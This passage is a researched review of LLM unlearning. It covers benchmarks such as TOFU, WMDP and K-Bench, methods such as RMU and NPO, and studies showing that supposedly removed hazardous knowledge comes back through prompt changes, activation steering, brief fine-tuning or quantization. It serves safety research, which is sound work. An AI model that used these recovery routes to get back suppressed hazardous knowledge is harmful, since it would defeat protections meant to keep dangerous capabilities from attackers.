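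2. Collect these ratios for the unlearned model and for the retrained one.
3. Apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Its p-value is the "forget quality". Researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as success, because the test can't tell the models apart.

A separate utility score is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the other invented authors, real authors and world facts, so one very bad result lowers it sharply even when the rest are good. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

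Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, and all of them failed. Even when Llama-2-7B had to forget only two authors, forget quality never rose above 0.01. On the larger tasks, the models that forgot well became unusable.

A p-value is an awkward measure of success, though, because the test can miss a real difference and is more likely to do so when it has less data. Scores on the small and large tasks aren't directly comparable, since the task with two authors has only 40 questions and the one with 20 authors has 400.

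### The other proposed tests

Liu and colleagues also call for testing with harder in-scope prompts, such as paraphrases and translations, and with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training.

Another test is membership inference, guessing whether an item was in the training data, typically from how well the model predicts it. If an attacker can still pick out the forgotten items, the model retains some trace of them. But Liu and colleagues note that the best attacks on language models do poorly at telling training data from other text, so passing this test may be only weak evidence of unlearning. A dishonest developer might also falsify the training record by replacing the deleted data with other data that produces nearly the same weights.

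Liu, Yao and their coauthors want to check whether unlearning harms other abilities, using general tests and difficult questions from just outside the scope of what should be forgotten. They recommend plotting forgetting against retained ability to show when a method improves one by sacrificing the other. They would also measure computing time and memory use, and check how well a method works as the forget set grows.

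### What happened when researchers checked the tests

By the end of 2024, most of the field was testing unlearning more narrowly. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from that year. Of these, 82% used one set of questions for what the model should forget and another for what it should retain, and 31% used the TOFU or WMDP benchmarks. The benchmarks' creators had warned against reading too much into the scores, but most papers that used the benchmarks cited them uncritically.

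Thaker and colleagues then made small changes to the questions, without jailbreaks or access to the weights. Some changes brought back supposedly forgotten information, and others revealed much more collateral damage than the original benchmark had. Methods had particular trouble with questions that involved both forgotten and retained material. Because these failures occurred on ordinary questions, they undermine the benchmarks more than a clever attack would. Some benchmarks also provided no separate data to unlearn, which encouraged researchers to tune their methods to the test questions.

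Two projects in 2025 tried to make unlearning tests more reliable. OpenUnlearning, a shared software toolkit, appeared in June with 9 algorithms and 16 metrics for three benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, which uses news articles and books. It also tests how reliable the metrics are. *K-Bench*, by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), later put the number of algorithms at 13. In October 2025, *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, which Sijia Liu coauthored, compared 12 methods on WMDP. It found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success because it doesn't measure a model's free-form answers.

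Even a good set of questions can't show what happened inside the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026), Ataee and Triantafillou examined 12 methods on four models and the same three benchmarks. They measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to each weight, before and after unlearning, on the material to forget, related material to keep, and general text from Wikipedia. Ideally, the sensitivities would change a lot for the material to forget and hardly at all for the other two.

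On WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B, only RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text, came close to that pattern, though the change was 7.05% for the target and 6.04% for related material. Three methods had almost no effect on anything. Four, including gradient ascent, changed the model's handling of general text by 11% to 22% and badly damaged its general accuracy. The other four, including NPO, affected related material at least as much as the target.

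After NPO, accuracy fell by 29% on the hazardous questions and 16% on related ones, which looks fairly selective. But internally, related material changed more than the target did (12% versus 6%). Across the 12 methods, the internal and external measures of selectivity were essentially uncorrelated. Ataee and Triantafillou don't claim to know whether the internal change is harmless or the questions fail to detect real damage. Their measure is therefore better for flagging models that need more testing than for certifying that knowledge is gone.

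Results also varied by model and benchmark. RMU had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B, and on Zephyr-7B it affected related material more than the target. On TOFU, most methods barely changed the Llama and Zephyr models internally. That may be appropriate for facts added by a little fine-tuning, but it makes TOFU a doubtful test of whether a method can remove knowledge learned throughout a model's original training.

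K-Bench, also from September 2026, tests models working as agents, which reason in steps and use tools. Yu and colleagues invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and asked for information about 1,000 of them to be forgotten. They put each secret in the model's weights, the prompt, a searchable text collection or a database. They checked six places where it might appear, including the agent's reasoning, the results returned by its tools and its final answer.

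When the secret was stored outside the model's weights, TOFU-style and MUSE-style tests detected nothing, but the Llama-3.1-8B agent revealed it in 22% to 86% of queries. This result reflects a limitation of the tests more than a failure of unlearning, since no change to the weights can delete a database record. It still matters to anyone who would use such a test to show compliance with a deletion request.

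The results for secrets in the weights are more troubling. Yu and colleagues tried 20 published methods, and none demonstrably removed the information. Some left it easy to extract, while others stopped the leaks only by breaking the agent. The best method also varied by model. Yu and colleagues had to adapt the methods to a common setup, so their findings don't refute each method's original benchmark results.

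ECO was the only method that kept the secrets from leaking while leaving the agent usable, scoring 0.91 out of 1 on Mistral-7B and 0.92 on Qwen3.5-9B. It prevents leaks by corrupting the input, and the secrets are still in the weights.

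## Can unlearning remove hazardous knowledge for good?

Nobody has yet shown that unlearning can remove hazardous knowledge for good, though recent methods are harder to undo than those of 2024. Liu and colleagues recommend unlearning as a safety tool because models can still give harmful answers after ordinary safety training. They suggest using it to defend against jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in the training data). Developers could apply it before, during or after safety training, though most research had tried it only before.

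Liu and colleagues warn that relearning, jailbreaks and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) have recovered supposedly forgotten material. Unlearning therefore defends against jailbreaks only if it removes the knowledge rather than just making it harder to reach.

Quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision, can undo unlearning even without an attacker. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, and the compressed format can store only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both values round to 0.5, so compression erases the change. A company that removes hazardous knowledge from a model and then quantizes it to run on cheaper hardware could bring back the knowledge by accident.

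### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced what became the standard test of unlearning hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Writing them cost more than $200,000. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more sensitive ones.

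The same paper introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations pointing in a random direction, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. It minimizes

average over F of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over R of ‖h − h₀‖²

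- F is hazardous text, such as biology papers, and R is ordinary text from Wikipedia.
- h is the activation at a chosen layer, and h₀ is what the original model would have produced there.
- u is the random direction, and c sets how far to push along it.
- α sets how much weight to give to leaving ordinary text alone.

The later layers then receive noise when the topic is hazardous, and the model answers about as well as someone guessing.

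The first draft of the paper used a predecessor called CUT, which pushed activations away from an "expert" direction and toward a "novice" one. These are its scores in percent, where guessing would give 25.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
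| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

RMU, which uses a random direction, did about as well. In a later test by other researchers, it cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.4% to 29.9% but its MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

CUT lowered overall MMLU accuracy only slightly, but it did more damage in subjects close to the knowledge it targeted. Accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but fell sharply in virology and computer security, including on introductory material. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

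They also had early evidence of robustness. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the unlearned model's activations did barely better than chance. An automated jailbreak broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had produced only gibberish from the unlearned version. However, this jailbreak test used just one question from each of the two subjects.

Researchers still use WMDP and RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests its own method on WMDP and compares it with RMU. It uses two small models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B. Much of the evidence therefore still comes from models far weaker than the ones people worry about.

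### Telling removal from hiding

If a little training brings an unlearned fact back, the training may have revealed hidden knowledge or taught the fact again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test designed to distinguish these possibilities.

They start from a strict definition of removal. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as they would have been if the true answer were 1949. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the unlearned model, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

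Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

1. Collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on 80% of the facts.
4. Test it on the other 20%.

The fine-tuning can't teach the model the facts in the last group, so if it answers questions about them correctly, those facts must have been in the weights all along. To check this reasoning, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and ran the fine-tuning on a model that had never learned those years. Its accuracy on the held-out people was at most 31.2%, not far above chance.

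The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The tests covered three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. These were RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent with a retain term. For knowledge from the model's original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even a model that had forgotten everything would have a recovery rate above zero, because it would guess some answers correctly. If the original model scores 70%, guessing among four options would give a recovery rate of about 36%.

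Unlearning more aggressively didn't solve the problem. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to retain fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still recovered much of the unlearned knowledge.

The invented birth years were easier to remove. Recovery was below 35% for two of the methods, though still high for RMU. Deeb and Roger added these facts by fine-tuning. TOFU adds its invented authors the same way, so this result is another reason not to rely on TOFU alone.

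A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the knowledge was only hidden, but a low rate doesn't prove it was removed, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might also produce one. The test also works only for separate facts. It can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as coding, because training on some coding problems helps with others.

### What attackers have recovered

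Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning is any better than ordinary safety training. They compared the unlearning methods RMU and NPO with a version of Zephyr-7B trained to refuse hazardous questions. They assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and a copy of the original model or an equivalent. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

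| What the attacker does | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary questions) | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Changes only the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Changes the activations as the model runs | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Briefly retrains the weights on non-hazardous text | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

None of these attacks gives the model the missing facts, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning. RMU was the easiest to undo in all three cases, probably because it leaves the knowledge in place and adds noise when it detects a hazardous topic. That would also explain why Li and colleagues' classifiers did not find the knowledge, since they were applied to activations that RMU had already scrambled. NPO was somewhat harder to undo, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. Longer retraining fully restored the hazardous knowledge for all three unlearning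 methods.

RMU's developers assumed a closed model whose users can't see the weights, and had already found that fine-tuning could undo RMU. These results therefore don't show that an ordinary user could break it through a chat window. They are close to decisive evidence against relying on RMU in a model with public weights. They also matter when a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model, since even harmless training data can undo the protection.

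Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found the same pattern with ordinary text, code and mathematics. They classify forgetting by whether brief fine-tuning reverses it and whether it damages other knowledge. Reversible forgetting was common, with or without such damage, and so was permanent forgetting that also damaged other knowledge. Permanent forgetting of the target alone was very hard to achieve, and they found only one case that seemed to qualify.

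In one experiment, a variant of gradient ascent lowered a model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. Brief fine-tuning raised it back to about 77%. This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's, because the fine-tuning used the forget set itself and could have retaught some of it. Xu and colleagues also found that when unlearning had made a model collapse, jailbreaks and quantization recovered nothing but fine-tuning could restore the model, so a developer who tested only with prompts would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

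### Making unlearning harder to undo

Liu and colleagues' own proposal is adversarial unlearning, a game between two players. The attacker looks for the best way to recover the forgotten knowledge, and the defender adjusts the weights so that even the best attack recovers little:

minimize over θ: (the most that any allowed attack recovers from θ) + λ × retain loss

Training a model against simulated relearning takes more computation than ordinary unlearning and protects only against the kinds of attack the developer plans for. Liu and colleagues ran no experiments of their own but cite a 2024 method by Tamirisa and colleagues that uses this approach. Deeb and Roger note that the method remained vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights.

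Several later methods come from Sijia Liu's own group. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), Fan, Jia and colleagues try to prevent relearning by looking for flatter minima, meaning weights whose forget loss stays low even if they change slightly. Suppose the forget loss rises by ½kδ² when the weights move a distance δ. With δ = 0.1, it rises by 1 if k = 200 but by only 0.01 if k = 2, so a change large enough to undo unlearning at the steeper minimum would have little effect at the flatter one. When other researchers later tested the method, the gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability.

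Changsheng Wang and colleagues (2025) use invariance training, which looks for a solution that holds across several training environments. It targets accidental relearning, which can happen when a customer fine-tunes the model for an unrelated task. Each method prepares for one expected kind of change, which is a weakness when an attacker can choose another.

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the unlearning objective but changed the optimizer, the procedure that uses the loss to update the weights. Most optimizers calculate exactly how the loss changes with each weight. A zeroth-order optimizer instead moves all the weights slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses. This gives a cruder estimate, but it amounts to minimizing the average loss over many slightly altered copies of the model, which favors solutions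 that still work when the weights change slightly.

Used alone, this optimizer produced less forgetting at first, but attacks reversed less of it. Alternating it with a standard optimizer gave a better balance. On a test based on the Harry Potter books, the combination beat both the standard optimizer and the flat-minimum method under 4-bit quantization and under relearning. It also beat both under relearning on WMDP, but after longer relearning there, the crude optimizer alone did better than the combination.

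The largest measured gains are in Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They examined the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and are common to many texts, while a long tail of minor directions carries details specific to each text. Existing methods mostly change the dominant directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. By their approximation, the share that relearning reverses along a direction is

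1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the amount of variation in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c·T = 1, relearning reverses 98% of the change where σ² = 4 but only 4% where σ² = 0.04. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the calculation, so that unlearning works mainly on the minor ones.

They used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their WMDP biology results with a base method called MLP Breaking, which disrupts the layers thought to store facts. CIR is an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant directions from each weight update.

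| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| With minor directions | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| With CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| With both | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With both techniques, accuracy after relearning is close to guessing and general knowledge is almost intact, a far better result than anything Deeb and Roger tested in 2024. Most of the gain comes from CIR, which lowered accuracy after relearning by 29 points. The minor directions lowered it by another 3. On cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% with both techniques and 37.2% with CIR alone.

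This method may still not remove the knowledge. Changing the directions that carry details of individual texts might hide each fact separately, and Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss knowledge hidden that way. Xiao and colleagues focused on relearning and left jailbreaks and quantization to future work. They also tried Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, with similar gains, but tested no larger models.

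Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed research through mid-2026 and concluded that none of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting. They argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, whereas suppression may be enough for copyrighted text. Deeb and Roger suggest that safety may require only that the knowledge be hard enough to reach, but they caution that this difficulty is hard to measure. Their caution seems justified, given how quickly researchers broke RMU after its promising early results.

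### Rebuilding what was removed

Even perfect removal of hazardous knowledge might not eliminate dangerous abilities. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that these abilities can arise from combinations of harmless knowledge. If unlearning removes knowledge of a particular software attack, the model may still be able to reconstruct the attack from general knowledge of programming and networks. Stephen Casper of MIT coauthored both this paper and the 2024 agenda.

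Removing the harmless ingredients too would make the model much less useful, because much of this knowledge is dual-use, with both good and bad applications. Security staff need to understand vulnerabilities to fix them, and a model without this knowledge may write insecure code. Whether an answer is dangerous can also depend on who is asking, which can't be determined from the weights. Barez and colleagues therefore consider privacy a more promising use of unlearning than controlling dangerous abilities, since a privacy request usually concerns specific data.

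Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often models reconstruct unlearned knowledge. It probably applies more to some subjects than to others. A capable model may derive a hacking technique from general principles, but it can't derive an arbitrary experimental result, just as it can't derive the year the WHO was founded. Removing such details could still slow down an attacker who lacks the expertise to fill the gaps. The protection is likely to weaken as models get better at reasoning, and it does little if the model can look the details up.

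Li and colleagues had partly anticipated the dual-use problem. They suggested giving the public access to the unlearned model and reserving access to the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. This makes the loss of useful knowledge easier to accept, but only if the developer keeps the original weights private.

### Filtering the data before training

A developer can also remove hazardous text before training, so the model never learns it. This is exact unlearning in advance, and it leaves no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text, more than ten times what existing methods applied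 after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, so it can't help with a model that already exists or a danger that nobody thought of in time. It also doesn't answer Barez and colleagues' objection. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

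The filter may have missed a lot of material, or the model may have built most of its hacking ability from ordinary programming knowledge. If the second explanation is right, filtering and unlearning will both work better for biology, where an attacker needs many specific facts, than for hacking, where a good programmer can work out much of what is missing.
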